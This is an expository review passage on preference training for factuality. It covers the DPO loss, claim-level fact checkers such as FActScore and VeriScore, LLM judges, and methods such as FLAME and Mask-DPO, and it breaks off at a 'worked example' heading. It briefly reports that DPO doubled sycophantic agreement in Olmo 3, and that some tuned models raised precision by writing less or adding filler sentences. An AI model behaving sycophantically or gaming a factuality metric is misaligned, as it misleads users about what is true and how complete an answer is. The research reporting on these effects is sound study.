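# Combining factuality and instruction-following preferences in direct preference optimization

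## Background: preference training, claim-by-claim fact checking and helpfulness ratings

Language models write fluent text that is sometimes false, which is usually called hallucination. One way to reduce it is to train a model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, an automatic checker estimates what share of each answer's claims is true, and training makes the more accurate answers more likely. Some researchers also reward answers for doing what the user asked. Early work of this kind, from 2023 and 2024, used a training method called direct preference optimization (DPO).

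### From pretraining to preferences

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge collection of documents. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this is a different task from following an instruction. A pretrained model given a request for a biography may well continue with more requests for biographies.

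The OpenAI team trained the model in stages. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learned to imitate answers that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which is often easier than writing a good answer. The team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings, and used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

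DPO keeps the rankings and drops both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal that RLHF already had: earn a high reward without drifting too far from a fixed reference model, normally the SFT model. For any reward function $r$, the best possible model $\pi^*$ under that goal has a known form. It is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward:

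$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, and $Z(x)$ a normalizing constant that nobody can compute in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But the equation also runs backwards: solve it for $r$, and the reward becomes an expression in the two models' probabilities plus a term in $Z(x)$. The standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Both answers share a prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that uses nothing but the pairs and the two models:

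$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $h(y)$ is the log-ratio of an answer, which measures how much more likely the model in training makes it than the reference model does:

$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The preferred ("winning") answer is $y_w$ and the rejected ("losing") one is $y_l$. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, and the frozen reference model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the data. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps $\pi_\theta$ close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

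Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that, for one pair, the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected answer −58, so it slightly favors the rejected answer. At the start of training, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. After some training steps, the model assigns −56 to the preferred answer and −64 to the rejected one. The log-ratio of the preferred answer is now −56 − (−60) = 4, and that of the rejected answer is −64 − (−58) = −6. Multiplied by 0.1, these become 0.4 and −0.6, a gap of 1.0. Since $\sigma(1.0) = 0.731$, the loss has fallen to $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$. The pair's weight in the gradient has also fallen, from 0.5 to 0.269, because DPO weights each pair by how badly the model still ranks it.

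The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, so it would still be 0.313 if they had moved to −62 and −70, even though both answers would then be less likely than before.

The formula also does not include the reason $y_w$ was preferred, which makes DPO convenient for factuality. The same loss works for factuality pairs, where the preferred answer has the higher factuality score, and for instruction-following pairs, where a rater found the preferred answer more helpful or better at doing what the prompt asked. But the model can also learn any other differences between the preferred and rejected answers, including unwanted ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the DPO stage more than doubled the rate of sycophantic agreement with the user in Olmo 3 7B, a recent open model.

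DPO is still widely used, though it is seldom the final training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version that answers without a visible reasoning trace was trained on about 2.2 million examples in the SFT stage and about 260,000 pairs in the DPO stage. Other developers have left DPO out. *Rufus-Air* (2026) returns to reinforcement learning against a reward model, so that the model learns from the answers it currently produces instead of a fixed set of pairs.

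### Checking an answer claim by claim

To build a factuality pair, someone has to score two long answers for truth, and long answers are rarely all true or all false. Even single sentences are often mixed. In biographies by the ChatGPT of early 2023, 40% of sentences combined supported and unsupported information, as Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found. Their measure therefore works on claims: short statements that each carry one piece of information. (They call them atomic facts, true or not.)

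The procedure has two steps. A language model breaks the answer into a list of claims. Then, for each claim, a retrieval system fetches passages from Wikipedia, and a second model decides whether they support it. The score of an answer $y$ with the list of claims $A_y$ is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } A_y \text{ that the source supports}}{|A_y|}$$

An answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that are correct. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses a faulty biography of Yo-Yo Ma to illustrate how text is split into claims. The first sentence describes him as a flutist born in Paris in 1951, which yields at least three claims: his instrument, his birthplace and his birth year. Only the birthplace is correct, since Ma is a cellist born in 1955, so the precision over these three claims is 0.33.

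A model's FActScore is the average over many prompts, excluding those it declined to answer. Human annotators gave InstructGPT 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-assisted PerplexityAI 71.5% on biographies of 183 people. With 26 to 41 claims per biography, each biography cost about $4 to annotate. The automatic version is far cheaper, and its best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores, but Min and colleagues warn that it is less reliable for individual judgments. This matters more for training than for a leaderboard, because errors that cancel out in an average over 183 biographies may not cancel out when two answers are compared to choose $y_w$.

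FActScore also rests on assumptions that suit biographies better than most other writing. These are that every claim is beyond debate, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all claims count equally, so a wrong birth year lowers the score as much as a wrong profession. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, disputed another assumption, that everything in an answer can be checked. If an explanation of plant pigments compared betacyanin to a superhero cape, FActScore would extract the comparison as a claim, find no support for it, and lower the answer's score.

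VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with enough detail, such as time and place, to identify it. It reads neighboring sentences for context, so it can replace "his" in "his films" with the person's name. It then uses each claim as a Google search query, and a model judges the claim against up to ten results. Three human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to those of SAFE, an earlier search-based checker, 93% of the time. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

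A claim that fails a fact check may be unconfirmed rather than false. When human annotators checked 320 claims against the search results, they found 55% supported and only 2.8% contradicted. The rest were inconclusive, often because the claim was too vague or no result mentioned part of it. Song and colleagues combined the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category. So when papers in this field count "false" or "erroneous" claims, they include some that the checker could not confirm.

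The number of verifiable claims per sentence varies widely with the prompt. GPT-4's continuations of recent nonfiction books contained 2.31 per sentence, while its short stories contained 0.03. A factuality score has almost nothing to measure in a story, so some methods first identify fact-based prompts, whose answers need factual knowledge, and apply the factuality signal only to those.

### Rating helpfulness

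The instruction-following signal once came from human raters, but now it usually comes from another language model acting as a judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two main ways to use such a judge. The judge can grade a single answer or choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Single grades take little compute and are easy to turn into pairs by matching the highest-scoring of several answers with the lowest. However, they can miss small differences that a direct comparison would catch.

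GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time in their tests, about as often as humans agreed with one another. But when it compared two very similar answers in both orders, its verdicts were consistent in only 65% of cases. The usual remedies are to randomize the order, or to run the comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Language models used as judges also tend to favor longer answers.

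Language models that judge helpfulness are unreliable fact checkers. In a 2023 test on ten math questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times out of 20, including on problems it could solve when asked directly. Judges have improved since, but *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) still describes even state-of-the-art models as unreliable at assessing the facts in a long answer, because they hallucinate too. This is the practical reason for keeping separate signals for factuality and helpfulness instead of asking one judge for an overall opinion.

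Judges also measure the finished model, through a win rate: the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer to that of a named comparison model. AlpacaEval, the benchmark that appears most often in this literature, has 805 prompts. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, give its formula as

$$\text{win rate}(m, b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(z_m, z_b, x)\big]$$

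where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of the tested model $m$ and the comparison model $b$ to the prompt $x$, and $f$ is the judge's probability of preferring $z_m$. If the judge returns 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three prompts, the win rate is 60%. A model scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%.

A win rate means little unless the comparison model is known. Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt only 71% of the time. In 2024, AlpacaEval's public leaderboard compared every model with GPT-4 Turbo. Studies of factuality training more often compare the trained model with another model trained from the same base. For example, *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compares its Llama-2 70B models with versions that had ordinary SFT, or ordinary SFT and DPO, so a 50%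 win rate there means the model is level with that version and doesn't show how it compares with GPT-4.

### Length, detail and the problem with precision

Response length and detail are different measures, though papers on factuality often use "shorter" and "less detailed" interchangeably to describe answers after training. Length is the number of characters, words or tokens in an answer. Detail, as Chen and colleagues define it, is the number of true claims. A model can therefore make an answer longer by adding false claims without changing its detail.

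A model might give three answers to the same request for a biography. The first contains 5 claims, all true. The second contains 20, of which 16 are true. The third is the first padded with 15 false claims.

| Answer | Claims | True claims (detail) | Factual precision | F1 with K = 5 | F1 with K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Long | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
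| Padded | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Precision handles padding correctly and ranks the third answer last. But it also ranks the short answer above the long one, which has more than three times the detail. If these two answers form a factuality pair, the short one becomes $y_w$, and DPO makes answers like it more likely. Over thousands of such pairs, a model can raise its precision just by learning to stop early. This is also easier to learn than staying accurate in long answers. As Chen and colleagues observe, a model can produce one correct fact much more easily than fifty without an error, and both answers would have perfect precision.

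Min and colleagues acknowledged that FActScore measures precision and not recall, and that a model that writes fewer facts may score higher. In their results, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two early chat models built on Meta's LLaMA, both had a precision of around 40%, although Alpaca averaged 17 claims per biography and Vicuna averaged 46.

The last two columns of the table show the fix that VeriScore adopted from SAFE, which is to combine precision $P$ with recall, $R = \min(S/K, 1)$. Here $S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ is the number an answer needs for full recall. The final score is their harmonic mean, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either one is low. Real models also change rank when scored by $F_1$ instead of precision, much as the invented answers do. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but an $F_1$ of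 only 73.5 with $K = 64$, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

The ranking depends on $K$, which someone has to choose. In the table, the short answer scores higher for any $K$ up to 6, and the long one scores higher from 7 on. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims that the tested models produced in a given domain. This is sensible, but it makes the standard for a complete answer depend on how much those models wrote. It also applies the same $K$ to a request for two sentences and a request for two pages in the same domain.

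The short answer is sometimes better. If the model can state only five facts correctly about an obscure person, it should make five claims. If the question is about a drug dose, the long answer's four false claims could do more harm than its eleven extra true claims do good. The right length depends on what the user asked for, which an instruction-following signal is supposed to capture. However, the judge providing that signal may reward the long answer without detecting its four errors. What does adding this signal change compared with factuality-only tuning, which trains only on factuality pairs?

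## Tuning on factuality pairs alone

The standard method for factuality-only tuning comes from Tian and colleagues. It worked well in their tests on biographies and medical questions, and their best version did not make answers less detailed. Later experiments showed that the results depend heavily on where the preferred answers come from.

### From ten answers to 45 pairs

The recipe needs prompts but no human-written answers. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, sampled with enough randomness that they differ. A scorer gives every claim in an answer a score between 0 and 1, and the average is the answer's score. Tian and colleagues then compare each answer with every other answer to the same prompt. The higher-scoring one becomes $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. Ten answers give 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, minus any ties, which they discard. Before DPO, an SFT stage trains the model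 to imitate all of the sampled answers, accurate or not.

Comparing all pairs produces a lot of training data from few prompts. The biography dataset covered 355 well-known people, 296 for training and 59 for testing. With ten answers per person, the training set yields up to 13,320 pairs. The medical dataset covered 200 common conditions, 150 of them for training, with six questions per condition. Six answers per question make 15 pairs, for a total of up to 13,500 training pairs. In many pairs, the two answers are almost equally factual. An answer with 14 true claims out of 20 beats one with 13, and the DPO loss treats that pair the same as one where the counts are 18 and 5.

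### Two ways to score a claim

The first scorer, FActScore, uses GPT-3.5 to list the claims and a small Llama model to check them against Wikipedia. This limits the method to topics with a good reference text, so all the people and conditions in the two datasets have Wikipedia pages.

The second scorer needs no reference text. It relies on earlier findings that a language model's confidence in an answer tends to track the chance that the answer is right. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, which has to be unambiguous. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", because the answers to "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might be split between the cello and basketball. Llama-1 7B then answers the question 20 times. The scorer groups equivalent answers, and the claim's score is the share in the largest group, so a largest group of 14 gives a score of 0.7.

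This number measures how consistently the model answers the question, which is not quite the same as whether its answers match the claim. If a biography gives 1951 as Ma's birth year and 18 of the 20 new answers give 1955, the false claim still scores 0.9. The method works to the extent that false claims concern questions the model answers inconsistently, and it cannot catch errors that the model repeats consistently.

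### What happened to true and false claims

Tian and colleagues counted the true and false claims in answers from two 7-billion-parameter models. Each cell below gives the average number of true claims per answer, followed by the average number of false ones.

| Model and task | SFT only | DPO, Wikipedia-scored pairs | DPO, confidence-scored pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 / 12.2 | 14.8 / 3.8 | 10.6 / 2.9 |
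| Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 / 5.2 | 17.1 / 2.0 | 11.3 / 2.1 |
| Llama-1, medical | 10.8 / 6.3 | 10.9 / 4.5 | 12.3 / 6.9 |
| Llama-2, medical | 11.8 / 6.8 | 12.5 / 3.5 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

With Wikipedia-scored pairs, true claims rose and false claims fell in all four rows, although the rise for Llama-1 on medical questions is too small to mean much. So factuality-only tuning does not have to reduce correct detail. The total number of claims still fell in three of the four rows, because false claims dropped by more than true claims rose. In the Llama-1 biographies, for example, the total fell from 25.9 to 18.6. The paper describes the tuned model's answers as "somewhat terser" but gives no length in words or tokens.

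Confidence-scored pairs did less well. They lowered the number of true claims in three rows and raised the numbers of both true and false claims in the fourth.

The team trained and tested with the same automatic checker, which could have inflated the gains, so they also hired reviewers to check Llama-1's answers against the relevant Wikipedia article. By the reviewers' count, accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions.

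The team did little testing of anything besides accuracy. GPT-3.5 judged whether each claim in a medical answer was relevant to the question, and only relevant claims counted as correct. The team skipped this check for biographies, where essentially every claim was about the right person. But an answer can be poor even if its claims are relevant. Some tuned biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order, and GPT-4 rated the tuned Llama-1 less conversational than the SFT version on 77.5% of 40 questions.

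The team also tuned Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had already trained with RLHF to be helpful. This is a simple way to use helpfulness and factuality preferences one after the other. Tuning on pairs scored against Wikipedia cut the model's false claims from 6.4 to 4.1 per biography and raised its true claims from 19.0 to 19.9, but its medical answers barely changed. The team did not measure whether the model stayed as helpful, and left open how best to combine the two kinds of ranking.

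The training and test prompts were of the same kind, all asking for a short paragraph of facts, so a model could lose the ability to write a poem or follow a formatting request without affecting these numbers. Lin and colleagues later tested a 70B model on general instructions and found that factuality-only tuning made it perform worse.

### When more accurate answers make a worse model

Before that larger experiment, Lin and colleagues ran a pilot on biographies with Llama-2 7B. They compared training on Llama-2's unaided answers with training on answers from a model that can look things up. The second model writes more accurate biographies, so its answers seemed likely to be the best ones to prefer for teaching accuracy.

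The training list contained 500 people. Biographies of five of them served as examples in the prompt, and Llama-2 7B wrote ten biographies of each of the other 495. For the retrieval-assisted version, the prompt also contained ten Wikipedia passages. All trained models then wrote biographies of 183 other people without any passages in the prompt.

| Llama-2 7B | FActScore | True / false claims |
|---|---|---|
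| No training | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| No training, with retrieval | 55.4 | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-assisted answers | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, own answers ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-assisted answers preferred to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

After DPO on its own ranked answers, the model made more true claims and slightly fewer false ones than after SFT. The gain of 3.7 points is much smaller than the 19 points that Tian and colleagues measured for Llama-2 biographies. The choice of people may explain part of the gap, since Tian's team used well-known people and Lin's sampled people of varying prominence. If the model has learned almost nothing about someone, all ten biographies it writes will be mostly wrong, and training on their ranking will improve it little.

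The model trained to prefer retrieval-assisted answers scored 23.5, well below the untrained model, even though these answers were far more accurate than the model's own.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the cause is unfamiliar knowledge. The retrieval-assisted biographies contain facts that Llama-2 could state only because the passages were in its prompt. DPO makes the model more likely to state those facts without the passages. A few mentions of an obscure chemist's doctoral adviser may teach the model that good biographies name the adviser, without teaching it who advised other chemists. When asked about a new chemist, it could then name an adviser even if it doesn't know who the adviser was.

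The claim counts fit this account. After this training, the model wrote 47.6 claims per biography, against 37.2 for the model trained by SFT on retrieval-assisted answers, with 0.8 fewer true claims and 11.2 more false ones. The retrieval-assisted model averaged only 34.5 claims on the test people, so the tuned model did not simply copy the extra length from the preferred answers.

### Is unfamiliar knowledge the cause?

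In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw the same failure in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so it is not specific to Llama-2. They sampled the preferred answers with a reference document in the prompt and the rejected ones without it. After training, the share of sentences free of hallucination fell from 49.2% to 39.4%, whereas their own method, which sampled both answers without a document, reached 77.5%. The model again wrote far more, with 2,224 sentences across the test set, up from 937 before training.

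But they suggest that the damage may instead come from using different prompts to generate the two answers in a pair, whether or not the facts are familiar. Text written with access to a document can differ in style and specificity as well as in truth, and DPO can learn those differences too. The two retrieval experiments cannot separate these explanations, because both combined unfamiliar facts with mismatched prompts.

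*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) offers a better test, although it uses SFT instead of DPO. It compares training texts from Wikipedia with texts the model wrote itself, for biographies, plot summaries and medical terms. In one comparison, an external checker removed every claim in the model's texts that Wikipedia did not support, so both sets were entirely true as far as the checker could detect. Both also had the same number of claims per training example. (DPO methods have a similar control, pairing answers of similar length.) The two sets differed in whether the model had produced the claims itself.

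On biographies, Llama-2 7B Chat's factual precision rose from 31.6% to 60.5% after training on its own true claims, but only to 32.9% after training on Wikipedia text. Mistral 7B reached 69.5% and 54.9%, respectively. On plot summaries, training on Wikipedia text lowered Llama-2's precision from 47.4% to 25.8%. Training on true statements can therefore make a model less accurate, as the unfamiliarity account predicts.

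The study then filtered the training texts with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. The researchers treat this prediction as a measure of what the model believes. When they kept only the Wikipedia claims that the probe accepted, Mistral's precision on biographies rose from 54.9% to 66.9%. Both sets of claims came from Wikipedia, so a difference in source cannot explain the gain. Using the model's own texts filtered by the probe gave the best results, 76.6% for Mistral and 65.9% for Llama-2. By the external checker's standard, about 14% of the claims in Mistral's probe-filtered biographies and 21% of those in Llama-2's were unsupported. In general, the probe's advantage over the external checker was largest for rare people and titles, where unfamiliar facts should be most common, though it was more even for medical terms.

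Part of the improvement came from the models writing less. When the researchers kept the same number of the model's own claims but chose them at random, Mistral's precision on biographies still rose from 29.6% to 53.4%, half of the total gain. Its biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 12, and it declined to answer 28.5% of the time, up from 1.2%. With the best filter, Llama-2's biographies fell from 78 claims to 13, and the number of true claims fell from roughly 25 to 8, a much larger loss of detail than any in Tian and colleagues' results. Some of this loss was by design, because the researchers had deliberately shortened the training texts.

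Second, the claims that only the probe accepted tended to be vaguer. For George Washington, they included "His mother remarried", while only the external checker accepted that he was born at Popes Creek Landing. Some of the resulting biographies contained hardly any information, and one stated only that Kurt Eberhard came to prominence. Precision and the number of true claims both count such a claim as much as an exact date, so neither measures the loss of detail. On TriviaQA, where short answers leave little room for vagueness, the probe did slightly worse than the external checker. Training on the correct answers, however, cut Mistral's accuracy there from 68.3% to 44.2%, which is again what the unfamiliarity account predicts.

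There is good evidence that unfamiliar facts do harm in SFT. The case is weaker for DPO, because none of these studies tested preferred answers that were retrieval-assisted but contained no unfamiliar facts. Either explanation is a reason to sample both answers in a pair from the model being trained, using the same prompt.

### Letting the model grade its own claims

If familiarity matters, the model itself might be useful for scoring claims. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, replaced the 20 resampled answers with a direct question. They gave the model a question and a proposed answer, and had it choose between "True" and "False". The probability of "True" is the claim's score, and the average over all claims is the answer's score. Unlike resampling, this method scores the claim itself, so a wrong birth year should score low even if the model gives the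 right year with high confidence.

Llama models were overconfident in this role, so the team first trained them to grade. They sampled 30 short answers to each of about 82,000 questions, labeled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, and trained the model to predict the labels. None of the reference answers came from the tasks used to test the final model. The model was also better at grading than at answering, so its grades could help improve its answers. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, Llama-2 7B picked the right option 54% of the time when asked directly. When the trained grader scored each option separately, the right one scored highest 70% of the time.

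To build the pairs, the team sampled 30 biographies per person. For Llama-2, they preferred each of the top 15 to each of the bottom 15, which gives up to 225 pairs from one prompt. They used only 50 people for training and 100 for testing.

| Llama-2 7B, biographies | FActScore | True / false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 40.5 | 8.8 / 12.7 |
| Pairs scored by resampling | 42.7 | 12.6 / 16.2 |
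| Pairs scored by self-evaluation, untrained grader | 42.7 | 8.5 / 11.2 |
| Pairs scored by self-evaluation, trained grader | 46.5 | 12.1 / 14.4 |

The trained grader gave the highest precision and raised detail by 37%, but the biographies also contained 14% more false claims, which precision alone doesn't show. Only the untrained grader reduced the number of errors on Llama-2, and it also slightly reduced the number of true claims. On the older Llama-1 7B, the trained grader raised the number of true claims from 7.7 to 8.5 and lowered the number of false ones from 16.9 to 13.5.

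The resampling method also behaved differently here than in Tian and colleagues' experiments, where it sharply reduced false claims in biographies. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their small number of training prompts caused the difference.

GPT-4 compared pairs of biographies for factuality, helpfulness, relevance and naturalness, and it favored the model tuned with the trained grader on all four. That model was compared only with the two other tuned models in the table, not with Llama-2 before tuning, so the result does not show whether factuality training made the biographies more or less helpful. On short questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the share of informative answers rose from 88% to 98%, so the model did not become more accurate by giving uninformative answers. The paper reports no response length in words or tokens and no test of following general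 instructions.

### Applying the preference sentence by sentence

All the DPO methods so far check claims one at a time but train on whole answers, so they lose the information about which claims are true. Suppose the preferred answer has ten sentences, eight of them true, and the rejected one has ten, five of them true. DPO trains the model to make the whole preferred answer more likely, including its two false sentences, and the whole rejected answer less likely, including its five true ones. For 7 of the 20 sentences, this is the opposite of what factuality training should do.

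Gu and colleagues remove those sentences from the loss. This is possible because the log-ratio $h(y)$ of an answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its sentences $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, each given the prompt and the sentences before it:

$$h(y) = \sum_i h(s_i), \qquad h(s_i) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}$$

Mask-DPO keeps only the true sentences of the preferred answer and the false sentences of the rejected one:

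$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{s_i \in \text{true}(y_w)} h(s_i) \;-\! \sum_{s_j \in \text{false}(y_l)} h(s_j)\Big]\Big)\Big]$$

In the example, eight sentences of the preferred answer and five of the rejected one remain unmasked. The masked sentences still serve as context for later ones, but the loss no longer rewards or penalizes them directly.

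The labels come from ANAH-v2, a model trained to find hallucinated sentences. For each of about 8,000 training questions, the team sampled 32 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and paired the best with the worst. On 177 questions about new topics, ANAH-v2 judged 49.2% of the original model's sentences to be free of hallucination. That share rose to 68.4% after ordinary DPO on the same kind of pairs, and to 77.5% with the mask. The original model produced 461 true sentences. Ordinary DPO lowered that number slightly and the mask raised it to 548, which makes sense if training with the mask no longer penalizes the true sentences in rejected answers.

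Because ANAH-v2 had also been used to choose the training pairs, the team repeated the evaluation with FActScore. The order was the same, but the differences were much smaller, with scores of 19.4% for the original model, 23.4% after ordinary DPO and 25.6% with the mask. With the mask, the number of true claims per answer barely changed, from 5.95 to 5.90. One possible reason for the discrepancy between the two evaluations is that ANAH-v2 counts a sentence without facts as free of hallucination. In the paper's sample answer about a Māori pendant, the trained model adds a summary and a sentence hoping that the explanation was helpful. Such sentences can improve the ANAH-v2 score without adding facts.

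Mask-DPO clearly reduced detail in biographies, which were not part of the training data. FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, but true claims fell from 16.8 to 12.2 per biography and false ones from 31.6 to 15.2. When the team applied Tian and colleagues' recipe to the same model, it scored 38.0% and kept 15.9 true claims. Mask-DPO therefore scored 1.4 points higher, but left almost four fewer true claims per biography and nearly nine fewer false ones.

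Gu and colleagues also tested abilities that have little to do with biographies. Scores rose from 84.9% to 86.2% on grade-school math and from 26.8% to 31.8% on graduate-level science questions. They fell from 52.7% to 47.7% on competition math, and by 2.4 and 1.2 points on two coding tests. The paper reports an improvement on a measure of fluency, but it doesn't report a win rate or response length in words or tokens.

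## Building two sets of preference pairs and training on both

Factuality-only tuning does not reward an answer for doing what the user asked. FLAME (factuality-aware alignment) adds this reward by ranking the same answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for factual precision. Each ranking produces a set of preference pairs, and one DPO run trains on both sets.

### Four answers, two rankings

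To avoid relying on human raters or a stronger model such as GPT-4, Lin and colleagues used self-rewarding, in which a model rates its own answers. They started with SFT of the pretrained Llama-2 70B on 3,200 prompts with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. They mixed in 1,630 grading examples, each with a prompt, an answer and a score from 1 to 5 with the reasoning behind it, so that the model would also learn to judge answers.

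The rest of the procedure works as follows:

1. Llama-2-Chat 70B writes about 20,000 new prompts.
2. The SFT model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model rates each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. It does this three times, and the mean is the answer's rating, $g(y)$.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest ratings form an instruction-following pair, with the higher-rated one preferred. If all four ratings are equal, the prompt gives no such pair.
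5. The SFT model decides whether the prompt is fact-based, by saying whether an answer needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia.
6. If so, an automatic checker computes the factual precision, $f(y)$, of the same four answers.
7. The answers with the highest and lowest precision form a factuality pair, with the more precise one preferred. The pair survives only if their helpfulness ratings differ by at most 0.5.
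8. DPO trains the SFT model on both sets of pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$.

Under the rating prompt in step 3, an answer's score is the sum of the points it earns for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being comprehensive and well organized, and showing expertise without padding. No point depends directly on whether the claims are true, so an answer can score 4 with half its claims wrong. Longer answers also tend to do well because several points reward coverage.

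The checker in step 6 follows the FActScore method with smaller models. A fine-tuned Llama-2 7B breaks each sentence into claims, and another 7B model judges each claim using ten Wikipedia passages. The retrieval system finds these passages using the prompt, not the claim, so the judging model uses the same ten passages for every claim in all four answers. This is reasonable for a biography request but works less well for some other prompts that the SFT model classified as fact-based, such as one asking for help with a cubic equation.

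The 0.5 rule in step 7 keeps the two answers in each factuality pair close in helpfulness. If each of the three ratings is a whole number, their mean is a multiple of a third, so the two answers' means can differ by at most one third of a point. The rule drops a pair whether the more accurate answer is much less helpful or much more helpful, even though both signals agree in the second case. Chen and colleagues later restricted length instead, and trained their DPO baseline only on pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 10%.

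### How many pairs, and how often training uses them

The procedure produced 18,454 instruction-following pairs but only 3,315 factuality pairs, because a minority of prompts were fact-based and probably also because the 0.5 rule removed many pairs. A variant without this rule, which picks one pair per fact-based prompt, produced 6,340 pairs. If that is roughly the number of fact-based prompts, about half of them gave no factuality pair under the 0.5 rule. An estimate of 6,340 fact-based prompts is consistent with their 32% share of the original 3,200 prompts.

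Fact-based prompts can contribute to both sets, as they did in FLAME. Lin and colleagues used the same 18,454 instruction-following pairs whether or not they also trained on the factuality pairs, and leaving out fact-based prompts would have reduced that number to fewer than 14,000. These counts are inconsistent with the description of FLAME in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), in which answers to fact-based prompts are ranked by precision and answers to all other prompts by helpfulness.

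Under a strict split, the model would get no helpfulness signal on factual questions. Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME and measured a much lower win rate than the original paper reported. If they built their training data the way they describe, the missing signal could be part of the reason. They themselves point to the reward models, which they had to replace because the originals were never released.

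Training ran for 500 steps with 64 pairs per step, or 32,000 draws. Lin and colleagues say they sampled uniformly "between" the two sets, which most naturally means that half of the draws came from each. In that case, training used each factuality pair 4.8 times on average and each instruction-following pair 0.87 times, giving factuality far more weight than the pair counts suggest. If they instead pooled all the pairs and sampled from the pool, training used each pair about 1.5 times on average, and only 15% of the draws were factuality pairs.

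### The changed supervised stage

FLAME also changes the SFT stage because, as the pilot study on biographies suggested, human-written answers may contain facts that the model does not know. The ordinary SFT model classified 1,013 of the 3,200 original prompts as fact-based. For each of these, Lin and colleagues replaced the human answer with ten answers from the pretrained Llama-2 70B. They gave that model five examples, as in the pilot, but this time used the most similar prompts in the dataset together with their human answers. The other 2,187 prompts kept their human answers, since an invented story, for example, is unlikely to teach the model unfamiliar facts.

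This produces a second SFT model, which replaces the first one throughout the procedure. It writes the four answers, rates their helpfulness and is the starting point for DPO. With this model, the procedure produced 18,603 instruction-following pairs and 4,211 factuality pairs, 27% more factuality pairs than with the first model.

Comparing the full method with ordinary training therefore changes several things at once, including the judge that rates helpfulness. The pair-construction experiments below avoid this problem because they all start from the ordinary SFT model.

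### A worked example

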